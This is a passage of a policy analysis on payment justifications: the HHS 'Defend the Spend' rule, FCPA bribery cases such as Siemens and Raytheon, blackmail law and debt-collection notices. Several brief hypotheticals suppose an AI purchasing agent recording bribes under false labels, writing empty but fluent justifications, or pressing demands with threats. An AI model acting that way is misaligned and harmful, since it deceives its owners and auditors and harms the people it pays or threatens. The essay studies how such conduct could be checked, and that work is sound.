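HHS briefly seemed about to require evidence as well as a written justification. After allegations of fraud at day-care centres in Minnesota, its deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, announced on 30 December 2025 that every payment from the Administration for Children and Families would need a justification and "a receipt or photo evidence". He said in a follow-up post that states would have to prove they were spending the money legitimately (WLRN, 2026). The next day a spokesperson said the extra checks applied only to the Child Care and Development Fund, which subsidises care for low-income families (Kramon and Brumfield, 2026, *What to know about Trump administration freezing federal child care funds*).

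In its notice to the fund's grantees, the Administration for Children and Families asked for a strong justification, among other things. It also required each grantee to attest that it had reviewed its fraud controls and was applying them, including checks on children's enrolment and attendance. The attestation makes the grantee accountable if the controls don't exist, but it is no better than the justification as evidence about a particular payment, since the grantee writes both.

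The Administration for Children and Families set stricter terms for California, Colorado, Illinois, Minnesota and New York, requiring them to submit a justification and receipts before any payment under three programmes (*HHS Freezes Child Care and Family Assistance Grants in Five States*, 6 January 2026). Together the programmes were worth about $10.6 billion to those states.

A receipt is better evidence than a justification, because someone other than the claimant normally issues it. But receipts don't settle the problem that worried HHS, which an HHS official describes in NPR's *Amid fraud claims, Trump admin announces more changes to federal child care* (2026) as centres that "bill for children who aren't there". A receipt shows that somebody paid a bill, and a photograph shows a room on one day. To find out whether forty children attended in December, a checker needs attendance records,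 ideally with something from outside the centre to compare them with. HHS asked Minnesota for attendance and licensing records, past enforcement actions and inspection reports on the centres it suspected. State inspectors write the inspection reports, so a dishonest centre can't simply produce a matching set.

The state writes the justification when it asks HHS for the money, which it then pays to the centres. If a centre bills for absent children, the state can honestly write "child care subsidies for December" without revealing the false claim. This is another case of the laundering problem, here with an intermediary that may not know about the false claim. An AI agent that pays one large supplier, which then pays others, would be in much the same position.

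The federal government often can't trace grant money past the intermediary either. *Tracking Taxpayer Dollars*, a review of public data on federal awards by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, covered about $959 billion of grant spending from fiscal year 2024. More than 74% of it could not be traced to any county, city or postal code. Most of the untraceable money was Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so the figure is weaker evidence about smaller grants. Still, a justification from the first recipient can't make up for missing records about the second recipient.

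The demand immediately delayed child care payments in Missouri, which wasn't one of the five states. *Feds demand Missouri justify child care expenses to receive delayed funding* (KSMU, 2026) reports that the state's child care office discovered in early January that it couldn't draw the money to pay almost 2,000 providers for December care. The office heard nothing from federal officials until a Thursday evening, sent a detailed breakdown the next morning, and still had no payment date. The director of one centre in St. Louis, where all 45 children were in the subsidy programme, decided not to take a salary until the money arrived. NPR found that many states didn't know what the promised "administrative data" meant, and a grantee can't satisfy a check without knowing what it has to show.

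### How much slower payments became

GAO's *Grants Management*, released in December 2026, has the best figures on delay, covering two HHS agencies. From January 2025 to June 2026, requests that went through Defend the Spend took a median of two days at the Administration for Children and Families and three at the Administration for Community Living, compared with one day for requests that skipped the review.

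A grantee can plan for a small delay of an extra day or two, but long delays are harder to plan for. At the Administration for Children and Families, 7,052 payments took more than a week in 2025, up from 578 in 2024. Even after this twelvefold rise, they made up only 3% of the agency's payments, though the 2025 count includes the months before the reviews began in April. HHS also changed other things about its grants that year, which may explain some of the rise. But reviewed requests also took longer than unreviewed ones, which suggests that the reviews caused delays, unless the reviewed requests were harder to process to begin with.

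The Administration for Children and Families recommends more "lead time" between requesting money and needing it. For grantees that draw money in advance, this conflicts with another rule, which the Office of Head Start repeats in the same webinar, that they should spend federal funds within 72 hours of receiving them. A preschool that requests money ten days before payday may get it eight days early and have to explain why it hasn't spent it, but if it waits until three days before, it risks missing payday.

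Requests for clarification make the wait less predictable. COGR quotes an email in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that a grantee may get a second and possibly a third request for more information. If the third answer doesn't satisfy the reviewer, the grantee has to start again. The agency said it could not give a time frame for releasing the money. Federal rules generally require reimbursement within 30 days unless the agency reasonably believes the request is improper, and COGR thinks some of the delays may have exceeded that limit.

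GAO also found that HHS had not documented how it protects the information that passes between its payment system and Defend the Spend, which can include personal data. GAO didn't report a leak. But any organisation that collects the reasons for all its payments in one place creates a target for theft, and a competitor could learn a lot from an agent's full written justifications.

### Six flags in 7,600 payments

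The Department of Labor also handles payments for the Education Department's career, technical and adult education grants. By May 2026 it had processed over 4,900 payment requests worth $1.3 billion, according to All4Ed's *OCTAE Infographic* (2026). A senior Education Department official later told Higher Ed Dive that the total since September 2025 had reached 7,600 payments worth $2 billion, and that reviewers had flagged six as needing further explanation.

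This number is good evidence for the official's claim that the rule is a light burden, but much weaker evidence that the rule works. The same flag rate could occur whether or not reviewers were missing improper requests. If all 7,600 requests were proper, a careful reviewer and one who approved everything would flag almost the same number. But if 76 of them, or 1%, were improper and each listed categories that added up to the right total, six flags would mean that reviewers missed at least 70 improper requests.

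Honest grantees could plausibly explain why flags are rare. The requests come largely from states, which draw on the same programmes year after year and employ people who know the forms. Labor's samples also show them what to write, so few will leave out a date or a category. That makes flags rarer whether or not the spending is sound. The rule may also have discouraged some bad requests before anyone wrote them, and a count of flags would miss those too.

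Flag rates seem to depend heavily on who reviews the justifications. COGR says that its members have reported dozens of Defend the Spend emails after requesting money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH asks grantees to justify in detail why they are drawing the funds and how they are using them, which is more open-ended than Labor's list of categories. Reviewers probably differ in what they accept as a sufficient justification, since university laboratories are unlikely to be so much less honest than state education departments.

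A follow-up check could distinguish a good review from a weak one. An auditor could pick 300 approved requests at random and compare each with its invoices, contracts and evidence of delivery. If all 300 were sound, the rate of bad requests among those approved would probably be below 1% (by a statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size). The agency could also add invented requests to the queue and count how many the reviewers stopped. Nobody appears to have published either kind of test.

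No agency appears to have published a count of frauds that the justifications exposed. HMP Global Learning Network's *HHS revises childcare payment rules restoring attendance based billing* gives the nearest figure, more than 245 tips alleging fraud after HHS opened a hotline and email address on 30 December 2025. Those tips came from people who contacted the agency, not from reviewers reading payment requests. The reviews may have caught fraud that hasn't been reported yet, since an investigation can take years, but after more than a year and a half of the rule, its supporters have no published case to cite.

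The department's inspector general has reported one fraud against the same HHS payment system, in which impostors took $7.8 million. A purpose statement is a poor defence against impostors. One who gets into a grantee's account can type "salaries and fringe benefits" as easily as the grantee can, or copy the grantee's earlier justifications from DOGE's public website. Checks on the account and on any change of bank details would work better.

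### Boilerplate

People who have to explain hundreds of similar payments will reuse their wording. The Project On Government Oversight found that just under 97% of 2.4 million federal award transactions had duplicate descriptions. The whole set contained only 75,577 distinct descriptions, and 15 of the 60 programmes used a single description for every record. In one mortgage insurance programme, more than 766,000 records covering $231 billion in loans all had the description "Single Family Forward Loan", while a disability programme for veterans used "SVCOMP".

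Agencies, not grantees, wrote these descriptions, and the spending predates the justification box, so they can't show what Defend the Spend's files look like. Grants also did better than the overall figure suggests, with unique descriptions for 29% of transactions, against 0.01% for loans. A repeated description can still be accurate, as when many loans are each for a family home. But the finding does show how little a mandatory text field may contain when nobody rejects generic answers.

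Under Defend the Spend, someone can reject a justification. The Department of Labor tells grantees that each justification must be specific to the payment and that it would not expect all of them to be the same. But a grantee can meet this requirement for payroll by changing only the dates and amounts each month. Agencies' sample justifications also encourage copying. NASA's, as quoted by COGR, is a request for reimbursement of "the pre-approved budget categories of Salaries and Fringe Benefits", wording that would suit nearly any research grant in the country.

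Some legitimate bills are also hard to explain briefly. COGR gives the example of a university that overspends its budget by $3,500 on a researcher's salary in June and has to wait for the next instalment of the grant to claim it. In July it buys $10,000 of equipment and bills $13,500 for equipment and personnel. The request is proper, but a reviewer who checked it against July's accounts would find no salary payment. The university will be tempted to write only "prior period adjustment". COGR's members also report emails objecting that a cost wasn't in the budget, although the rules let grantees move money between budget lines. Checks like these must allow for late billing and permitted budget changes, or they will block legitimate payments.

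Reviewers who care mainly about wording can end up giving it more weight than the records. The Department of Agriculture warned grantees that it would return a payment whose justification didn't follow its guidance "even if the documents are correct". That may be a sensible way to train people to fill in a form, but reviewers trying to detect fraud should give more weight to the records.

An AI agent could write a fresh and specific justification for every payment with almost no effort, so the burden on the payer, which is most of what grantees complain about, would largely disappear. Duplicate text would also disappear, even where the agent had nothing new to report. Duplicate text at least shows a human reviewer that nobody thought about the justification. Forty well-written paragraphs may carry no more information than the same sentence repeated forty times, and they take much longer to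 read.

### Better text or better records

Supporters of Defend the Spend mainly argue that the old system paid too readily and that the new one would make spending more open. Fierce Healthcare's *DOGE slow-walks healthcare grants, takes over internal clearinghouse* reports DOGE's complaint that the HHS office in charge processes $215 billion a year in grant payments, often without requiring documentation or an explanation. DOGE also said, in a statement quoted by Advisory Board (2025), that the public would be able to see the spending line by line for the first time. Murray Bessette, the official behind the Education Department's memo, told reporters that the rule places little burden on grantees and improves oversight. His department also expects it to replace some of the emails already exchanged about unclear requests.

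The complaint about unexplained payments is fair about the moment of payment, but grants are also checked before and after it. COGR has charted the existing checks, which include the agency's review of the proposed budget, its approval of significant changes, and the grantee's certification of its costs. School superintendents make the same objection to the Education Department's version of the requirement. Their association's advocacy director, Sasha Pudelski, told members that the paperwork would take staff time away from teaching without improving accountability much. These critics represent the people who have to write the justifications, so they have an interest in playing down their value. But the evidence published so far supports their claim that the requirement imposes a visible burden without visible benefits.

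Their alternatives also deserve consideration for AI agents. COGR would exempt grantees with clean audits and let the approving official record a short reason based on the grantee's risk assessment and progress reports. These changes would make the official responsible for the writing again, as in the executive order, and focus attention on the grantees most likely to cause trouble. However, a careful briber would also have a clean record.

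COGR's second-best option is for agencies to build a system that accepts spending data directly from a grantee's accounts. If the data included payees, a reviewer of the Labor sample could see the firm, date and amount for each payment within the $140,000 for contractors. An unusual $8,000 fee would appear on its own line, and someone could compare it with a contract or a register of company owners. A purchasing agent's owner already has this information and could give the checker access to it, alongside the written justification, on the first day.

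## Bribes recorded as consulting fees

A company's accounts usually show who received each payment, but the description of the payment can be false. In the United States, a false description can break the law even if nobody proves that the payment was a bribe. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) bans bribes to foreign officials and, at 15 U.S.C. 78m(b), sets accounting rules for "issuers", which are mainly companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. The Justice Department brings criminal cases under the act, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, brings civil ones.

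### The accounting rules

The SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions* sets out two duties for issuers. Their books must "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions. Their internal controls must give reasonable assurance that, among other things, staff carry out transactions as management authorised. An entry such as "consulting fee" is close to a purpose statement, but a bookkeeper can write it after the payment.

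The first duty has no materiality or scienter requirement, according to SEC Actions' *The FCPA*, a commentary on the law. A company can therefore be liable for a false entry too small to matter to investors, even if nobody knew the entry was false. A criminal charge does require someone to have acted knowingly and wilfully. In practice, both the Justice Department and the SEC have mostly pursued large bribes or systematic patterns of smaller ones, according to their joint *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*.

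According to the guide, a company can be liable for a false entry even if some element of bribery is missing, such as the use of interstate commerce. The accounting rules also make proof easier, since a prosecutor who shows that a "consulting fee" bought no consulting has shown that the entry is false. Proof is harder if the consultant did some work, because the entry is then partly true and the prosecutor has to explain the rest of the fee.

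The guide lists 14 labels under which companies have hidden bribes. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **work that somebody should have done:** commissions or royalties, consulting fees, sales and marketing expenses, scientific incentives or studies, after-sales service fees, supplier or vendor payments, and "customs intervention" payments;
- **general spending:** travel and entertainment, petty cash withdrawals, and miscellaneous expenses;
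- **entries that need not be payments to an outsider:** rebates or discounts, free goods, write-offs, and intercompany accounts.

A purpose statement is most useful for the first group, because a checker can ask to see the work. The third group can escape a rule that covers only outgoing payments.

### Siemens

The SEC's *Complaint* (2008) against Siemens, the German engineering company, counts at least 4,283 payments to bribe officials between March 2001 and September 2007. They totaled about $1.4 billion, an average of roughly $327,000 each. The SEC counted another 1,185 payments, worth about $391 million, that Siemens had not properly controlled and that went at least partly to other illicit purposes, such as embezzlement and bribes to private firms. Siemens did not dispute the government's account.

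About 70% of the $1.4 billion went through consultants and payment intermediaries. Schubert and Miller (2009) explain in *At Siemens, Bribery Was Just a Line Item* that Siemens usually paid a fee to a local consultant with ties to the country's leaders, who then delivered the cash to officials. Bribes were typically 5% or 6% of the contract's value, though in some countries they reached 40%. Siemens acknowledged having more than 2,700 consultant agreements worldwide.

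On paper, the agreements called for legitimate services. On several metro projects in China, Siemens agreed orally to pay a consultant a percentage of the project's value and wrote the contract only after it had won the work. The consultant's subsidiaries then sent invoices. According to the statement of facts that Siemens agreed on with the Justice Department, employees often put agreements in writing only when they needed documents to support a payment.

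A rule that an agent must state a purpose before it pays is weaker when someone can write the consulting contract after the award but before the transfer. That contract would satisfy the rule, even though its author already knew what payment it had to justify. A record made on the day the company hired the consultant, in a system that prevents backdating, is more useful.

Siemens recorded bribes under ordinary-looking descriptions. It called them "consulting fees" or "legal fees" in Argentina and payments for "studies" in Venezuela, according to the Justice Department's *Sentencing Memorandum*. Project sheets for medical equipment sold in Vietnam described the bribes as "room preparation".

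Siemens had once recorded such payments more openly. Its cost sheets used the letters NA, short for a German tax term meaning "useful expenditures", for payments to third parties that included bribes. Until 1999, German law didn't forbid bribing foreign officials and let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes, so staff had little reason to hide them. After the law changed, managers in the telecommunications unit met to discuss how to disguise the payments better. A statement that openly gives a bad purpose therefore most likely comes from someone who doesn't expect punishment, which might describe an AI agent better than a human bookkeeper.

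#### The warnings

People inside and outside Siemens raised the alarm repeatedly:

- In April 2000, the managing board rejected a proposal from the company's general counsel for a central list of consultants and a committee to review them.
- In June 2000, company lawyers warned about secret accounts that Siemens kept off its books. The accounts stayed open after its shares began trading in New York.
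- In autumn 2003, the outside auditor, KPMG, flagged €4.12 million in cash that staff had taken to Nigeria. A compliance lawyer investigated for one day and reported that this was not an isolated event. Siemens disciplined nobody.
- In May 2005, the board learned that an outside law firm had found 126 older payments to Liechtenstein accounts, worth €190 million, whose recipients it couldn't identify.
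- In November 2005, an executive told the board that most regional compliance officers, when asked for their consulting agreements, had said that they had none or could see no violations. He doubted this, but nobody followed up.
- In April 2006, the auditors reported at least 250 suspicious payments through a single intermediary.

Better purpose statements would have done little about this, because the existing checks already produced warnings and the people who received them had reasons not to act. The compliance office's job included defending the company against prosecutors as well as preventing violations. Until 2007, it had a part-time head and at most six full-time lawyers, for a company with over 400,000 employees.

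Employees also got around the controls. Siemens required two signatures on major documents, but some approvers signed on sticky notes and removed them later. One official approved payments for the Russian subsidiary although he couldn't read the language of the supporting documents. Staff made some payments manually to avoid the documentation that the automated system required. A company that checks every payment its AI purchasing agent makes could leave the same gap if an employee can still send money another way.

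Some tighter rules may have helped. In August 2004, Siemens restricted bank accounts held by employees or third parties. Of the roughly $211 million that went through slush funds, only $2.3 million left after September 2004. The drop can't all be credited to the policy, because much of the money may have gone out well before it, and an Italian judge had recently ruled that the evidence suggested Siemens saw bribery as a possible business strategy. In June 2005, Siemens banned success fees for consultants and required compliance officers to sign off on their agreements. The SEC thought the 2004 and 2005 measures were partially effective, but improper payments continued at least until the police arrived.

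#### How the scheme came out

Prosecutors in Italy, Liechtenstein and Switzerland who were investigating suspicious transactions asked German prosecutors for help and sent them lists of Siemens employees. On 15 November 2006, about 200 officers searched the company's headquarters and several executives' homes. The people they arrested included Reinhard Siekaczek, a former manager who had run the telecommunications unit's bribery budget. He cooperated at once. He had already hidden about three dozen folders of copied payment records so that nobody could claim he had acted alone.

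Foreign investigators exposed the scheme by following money through banks, not by spotting the false entries in the company's books. The books became useful once there were other records to compare them with. For that comparison, the company's lawyers and investigators conducted more than 1,700 interviews and collected over 100 million documents. Together with an outside auditor, they billed 1.5 million hours.

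The Justice Department counted about $1.36 billion in payments by Siemens. It classed $805.5 million as wholly or partly corrupt and the other $554.5 million as having unknown purposes. The SEC's total for bribes was larger, possibly because civil cases have a lower standard of proof, but neither agency explains the difference. Prosecutors could hold Siemens responsible for its records without first establishing what the unexplained two-fifths of the money was for.

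The parent company pleaded guilty to accounting and internal-control offences and paid a criminal fine of $448.5 million. Three subsidiaries paid $500,000 each, and the Bangladeshi and Venezuelan ones admitted conspiring to bribe as well as to falsify records. Including payments to the SEC and the German authorities, Siemens paid about $1.6 billion in total. Schubert and Miller report that the department let the parent plead to these offences rather than bribery because Siemens had cooperated and because a bribery plea would have barred it from bidding for US government contracts. The SEC's civil complaint, however, did allege bribery.

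### Work that never happened and work that did

Siemens used both fabricated purposes, where nobody provided the service, and laundered ones, where real deliveries or work disguised a payment for a decision. Different records would have exposed each kind.

The clearest fabrication concerned power plants in Israel. Siemens paid about $20 million through a consultant that was supposed to find sales opportunities and provide "market intelligence". The consultant was a Hong Kong clothing company with no expertise in power generation. Its owner and manager was the brother-in-law of the chief executive of Siemens' Israeli subsidiary.

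A purpose statement would have been useful here. A payment to a clothing company with no stated purpose might be for uniforms, but a clothing company would not be expected to sell "market intelligence" about power plants. Anyone with a company register could have noticed the mismatch without knowing about the brother-in-law or the Israeli official who received some of the money.

In Venezuela, Siemens paid a consultant in Dubai about $2.6 million for workshop equipment that a different supplier provided. A checker who asked only whether the equipment had arrived would have passed this payment. The checker would have needed the delivery note to see who sent the equipment. Siemens also signed agreements with a consultant in Cyprus that named other projects, to move money to a metro project in Valencia. For those agreements, a checker should have asked whether the named projects had received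 any advice.

Iraq is a better example of laundering. Under the Oil for Food programme, the United Nations let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on humanitarian supplies. Iraqi ministries demanded a 10% kickback from suppliers, so Siemens subsidiaries added about 10% to their contracts and sent them to the UN for approval. Because the contracts were for real goods and services, such as power-station parts, a UN official who asked what the payment was for would have received a true answer.

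The price history could have exposed the padding. On four contracts with one subsidiary, the value rose by about 10% between the first bid and the signed order. A rise can be innocent, for example if the customer orders more, but the same percentage on four contracts needs an explanation. The subsidiaries then recorded the kickbacks on their own books as commissions for after-sales services that nobody provided. The scheme therefore disguised the purpose of the money from the UN and also invented a purpose for the company's accounts.

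| Record | If nobody did the work | If somebody did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliverables | Missing, unless someone forges them, as Siemens' consultant in China did | Present, so they support the cover story |
| Market price | Of little use, since a fake fee can match the going rate | Shows the excess, if comparable prices exist |
| Ownership and line of business | Can show that the payee couldn't do the work | Can show a tie to the official or the buyer |
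| Timing | A contract written after the award suggests that someone made it up | A fee soon after the award is suspicious, but honest success fees also fall due then |

None of these records shows what an intermediary did with its fee. In Venezuela, bank records revealed payments from the consultant's companies to officials and people connected to them, but a paying company doesn't normally see its consultant's bank statements. The company can ask for audit rights in the contract, as one does in one of the guide's hypothetical cases. A consultant who intends to pass money on can refuse, or use an undisclosed account.

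The guide describes a case in which financial firms paid a sales agent more than $90 million in commissions to win business from Libyan state institutions. The institutions placed about $3.66 billion with the firms, so the commissions came to roughly 2.5%. The agent won the business by spending part of the money on bribes to senior officials. The description "sales commission" was accurate but incomplete. To detect the bribes, a checker would have needed to know what such agents normally earn and why this one was so successful.

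### Raytheon in Qatar

A settlement from October 2024 shows that companies still use purchases from consultants to hide bribes. According to the SEC, the American defence company Raytheon, now called RTX, used sham subcontracts with a supplier to pay nearly $2 million in bribes to Qatari military and other officials between about 2011 and 2017. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the subcontracts were for studies of air defence operations and were meant to gain a Qatari air force official's help in winning contracts.

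These purposes were fabricated, and the obvious way to test them is to check whether anyone could have produced the studies. Corruption Tracker's *Raytheon's Dirty Business in Qatar* describes the supplier as a Qatari company founded in May 2012. A company register would have shown how new it was. That alone proves little, since honest firms also start out new, but a new firm selling specialist military studies should be able to name the people who wrote them.

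The second scheme was closer to laundering. The SEC found that, from the early 2000s into 2020, Raytheon paid more than $30 million to a relative of Qatar's ruler as its representative, though he had no background in military contracting. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of enforcement cases, Raytheon's own checks had raised warnings about him, and the two schemes together brought profits of about $37 million. Introductions to the right people may be a genuine service, so it is hard to show that the label "local representative" was false. His family tie might have made him better at providing that service honestly, but it was also the main reason to worry about the payments.

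The charges differed from those in the Siemens case. The Justice Department charged Raytheon with conspiring to break the FCPA's bribery ban and an arms export law, then agreed to defer prosecution for three years. The SEC's settlement covered bribery, books and internal controls. The export charge concerned undisclosed fees and commissions, which US rules require companies to disclose when they total $100,000 or more on defence sales worth at least $500,000. Here too, the disclosure requirement allowed prosecutors to bring a second charge but didn't prevent the bribes.

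### How often intermediaries appear

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, oversees an international convention against bribing foreign officials. In 2014 it analysed 427 bribery cases. Intermediaries took part in three-quarters of them, and 57% of the cases involved bribes to win public contracts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Who knows when bribes are paid?* (2014). According to Mondaq's *Foreign Bribery Report Issued by OECD*, the intermediary was an agent, distributor or broker in 41% of cases, and in another 35% it was a company, such as a subsidiary, an offshore entity or a local consulting firm.

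Most bribes in the sample involved an intermediary, so payments to intermediaries are a sensible place to look for bribes. But the sample doesn't show how many such payments are corrupt, and most intermediaries could still be honest.

Routine checks play a modest role in detecting foreign bribery, judging by how cases came to light. Companies or individuals reported the bribery themselves in 31% of cases, and requests for help between countries' authorities accounted for 13%, according to HFW's *OECD Foreign Bribery Report* (2015). International Business Times' *OECD Foreign Bribery Report* adds that local law enforcement uncovered 13%, journalists 5% and whistleblowers 2%.

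Self-reported cases start in different ways. Siemens reported itself to the US authorities only after German police had searched its offices. In a later analysis, the OECD found that internal audits had produced the information in 24% of self-reported cases. If that share also held for the 2014 sample, internal audits would account for about 7% of all cases in it. This is a rough estimate, because the two analyses cover different sets of cases.

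These data have bigger problems. BRINK News' *Detecting Bribery of Foreign Officials* notes that the original source of detection was unknown in most of the hundreds of schemes that the OECD reviewed for its later report. The data also omit undetected bribes, which presumably include those with the most thorough false paperwork. They don't show how many bribes an internal check stopped before payment either, since a refused payment may never become a foreign bribery case.

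### When software writes the false entry

The FCPA forbids any "person" to knowingly falsify an issuer's books. The definition covers people, companies and governments, so a prosecutor can't charge an AI agent with the offence. The owner can correct, retrain or withdraw the agent, which may prevent the next false entry but costs the owner little.

The company can still be liable, because the duty to keep accurate books doesn't depend on knowledge or intent. An issuer whose agent records a bribe as "market advice" has inaccurate books even if no human knew. This partly closes a gap in the permit example, where a false-statement case might fail because the person responsible didn't know the statement was false. However, the liability is civil, and the rule doesn't apply to private companies, which will own many purchasing agents.

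Criminal liability generally requires that somebody knew what was happening. The guide explains that a company is liable for offences its employees and agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. "Agent" in that rule traditionally means a person or a firm, and it is an open question whether a court would extend the term to software.

Staying ignorant doesn't necessarily protect an owner, either. Under the bribery provisions, someone who is aware of a high probability that an intermediary will pass money to an official counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. An appeals court upheld the conviction of a businessman who had serious concerns about his partner's practices in Azerbaijan and "worked to avoid learning" the details. By analogy, a manager who tells an agent to get a permit by Friday, gives it a budget and never reads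 its purpose statements could be taking a similar risk. The case against the manager would be stronger if someone had flagged some of those statements and the manager had ignored them.

The Siemens case offers some evidence of how the threat of punishment affects people who process bribes. A senior manager in the medical division approved 26 improper payments to consultants in China, then refused to continue because he worried about what would happen to his family if he went to prison. His division's finance chief pressed him to carry on, but he still refused. In 2004, Siekaczek reluctantly signed a document stating that he had followed the compliance rules. He quit soon afterwards but kept working for Siemens as a consultant.

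These two people were part of a scheme that ran for years, so fear of punishment clearly didn't stop it. But it did make one approver refuse, and fear of taking the blame alone led Siekaczek to preserve evidence. A company that replaces its approvers with software loses both of these checks, because an AI agent has no family to worry about and no reason to hide copies in case its colleagues turn on it. It may refuse for other reasons, such as its training, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

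Logs that the owner can't delete could replace the hidden folders. Some of the emails about the Bangladeshi bribes ended with the request "kindly delete this mail once the purpose is done". An agent's purpose statements would be much harder to lose if an outside party held a copy from the moment of payment.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives answer for records that other people write, by requiring an issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. The guide describes a former chief executive who directed bribes to Iraqi and Indonesian officials, had them recorded as commissions and travel fees, and signed false certifications. The SEC charged him over both the certifications and the false entries, and he paid a civil penalty. A company could similarly name a manager to certify what its purchasing agent declares. Because the certification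 covers only what the signer knows, the manager would be safest knowing as little as possible, so they would also need a duty to sample the payments.

For an AI agent, the separate offence works mainly by giving the owner a reason to check. That could help a lot when the owner is careless or the agent has misbehaved on its own, but it helps less when the owner wants the bribe, because a company that already risks prosecution for bribery may not be much deterred by a second charge.

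### Enforcement since the 2025 pause

Any deterrent depends on enforcement. On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general, in Executive Order 14209, to stop opening new FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review existing ones while the Justice Department wrote new guidelines. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the guidelines on 9 June 2025, which allowed new cases with approval from senior officials.

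Under the guidelines, prosecutors should give priority to bribery linked to drug cartels and other international criminal groups, bribery that deprives American companies of business, and threats to national security. They should focus on serious misconduct, such as large bribes and sophisticated efforts to hide them, rather than routine business practices. A scheme like Siemens' could still qualify. Prosecutors should also focus on crimes by individuals and not attribute vague wrongdoing to corporate structures. A false entry that an AI agent wrote without any employee's knowledge would fit that policy poorly, even though it could still put the company in breach of the accounting rules.

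Neither the order nor the guidelines changed the statute. The Justice Department still had its *FCPA Resource Guide* page online in July 2026, but that is weak evidence of how actively prosecutors are enforcing the law. Companies can't safely treat a period of little enforcement as permission, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge and six to bring a criminal accounting charge. A bribe that a company paid and mislabelled in March 2025, during the pause, could still lead to an accounting charge in early 2031.

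## Demands that must state their basis

When an AI agent demands money, the purpose statement gives the basis of the demand, meaning why the recipient supposedly owes the money. Requiring the agent to state that basis lets both the recipient and the agent's own checker verify it. The target of extortion has good reason to challenge the demand and may hold records that disprove it, whereas both sides of a bribe usually want to hide what the payment is for. But a demand with a sound basis can still be extortion because of the threat that comes with it.

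### When a demand becomes blackmail

In England and Wales the main offence is in section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, under the heading *Blackmail*. A person commits it by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces", either for gain or to cause someone a loss, and can go to prison for up to 14 years. Menaces are threats. Whether particular words amount to menaces is an objective test, according to *The Law of Blackmail*, an online guide to the case law. A demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both of these things:

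- that they have reasonable grounds for making the demand;
- that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it.

Suppose a creditor with a genuine claim to $8,000 threatens to burn down the debtor's warehouse. The creditor has reasonable grounds for the demand, but can't claim to think arson is a proper way to press it. A creditor who honestly but wrongly believes in a debt and threatens to sue is in a much better position, because liability under the section depends on what the person believed, not on whether the money was due. A purpose statement provides evidence about the grounds for a demand but not about the means used to press it.

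A test based on belief is hard to apply to an AI agent. If a manager tells an agent to collect a debt by any method that works, and then never reads the letters it sends, a court would have to decide who made the demand and what that person believed. The agent's stated basis would help the manager's defence only if the manager had read it.

18 U.S.C. 873, one of several American blackmail laws, makes it a crime to demand or receive money "under a threat of informing, or as a consideration for not informing" about a violation of federal law. The maximum prison term is one year. The statute covers only threats to report federal violations, but its text contains no exception for people with a genuine claim to the money. A creditor who offers not to report a debtor's federal safety violation if the debtor pays a valid invoice is therefore taking a serious legal risk.

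The threatened act can be lawful under either statute. Anyone may report a supplier's safety violations to the regulator, and some people have a duty to. The offence is using the threat of a report to get money.

### What American debt collectors must state

American debt collectors already have to state the basis of their demands. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is the main federal law, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through a rule called Regulation F. CFPB's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2021) set out what a collector must tell a consumer at the outset and supplied a model "validation notice". The collector must provide this information in its first communication or send the notice within five days. Under CFPB's *Notice for validation of debts*, the contents include:

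- the collector's name and an address for disputes;
- the current creditor and, for debts from financial products such as credit cards, the creditor on an earlier reference date (the "itemization date");
- the amount due on that date, with any interest, fees, payments and credits since then;
- the current total;
- the date by which the consumer can dispute the debt.

The collector can't leave any line of the itemisation blank. If it has charged no fees, it must write "0" or "none", or state that there were none. This requirement is much stricter than BNP Paribas's, which lets clients skip the purpose field.

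At the bottom of the notice, the consumer can tick "This is not my debt" or "The amount is wrong", or give another reason. They have at least 30 days to dispute the debt. If they do so in writing, the collector must stop collecting the disputed part until it sends verification or a copy of a court judgment. Someone who knows the facts can therefore halt the demand, which a purpose code doesn't allow anyone to do. But the protection depends on the recipient objecting, and people frightened by a threat are among the least likely to object. If the consumer does nothing, the collector will assume that the debt is valid.

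The act also bars a collector from threatening action that it can't lawfully take or doesn't intend to take. It can't threaten to have someone arrested over an ordinary credit card debt, or threaten a lawsuit that it has no plans to file. The ban is useful against bluffs, but it doesn't cover sincere threats of lawful action. A collector who threatens to report the debtor to a regulator, and means it, might breach other parts of the act, such as its ban on harassment, but not this one.

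Few demands by a company's purchasing agent would fall under these rules, because the act covers personal and household debts and mainly binds firms that collect for someone else. A company that writes to its supplier about storage charges is collecting its own debt from another business. A rule on agents could still copy the notice.

There is little evidence on how well the notice works. Representative Maxine Waters cited the CFPB's count of about 81,500 debt collection complaints in 2018 when she attacked the proposed rule as too weak, according to CU Times' *CFPB Debt Collection Plan Would Harass Consumers* (2019). Those complaints predate the notice in its current form. Later counts wouldn't show whether it works either, since a complaint may concern a genuine debt or a rude phone call, and people who learn their rights from the notice may complain more. A better test would be to compare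 a random sample of notices with the original creditors' records and count the debts that were invented or overstated.

The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Notice for validation of debts* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. But support for it has weakened. According to RMAI's *Trump Shifts CFPB Pick to Treasury*, a trade association alert, the CFPB has withdrawn 67 guidance documents, including some on the debt collection act and Regulation F, though it might reissue some of the 67. The bureau's 2026 plans also include several deregulatory proposals, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

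### Why people veil threats and bribes

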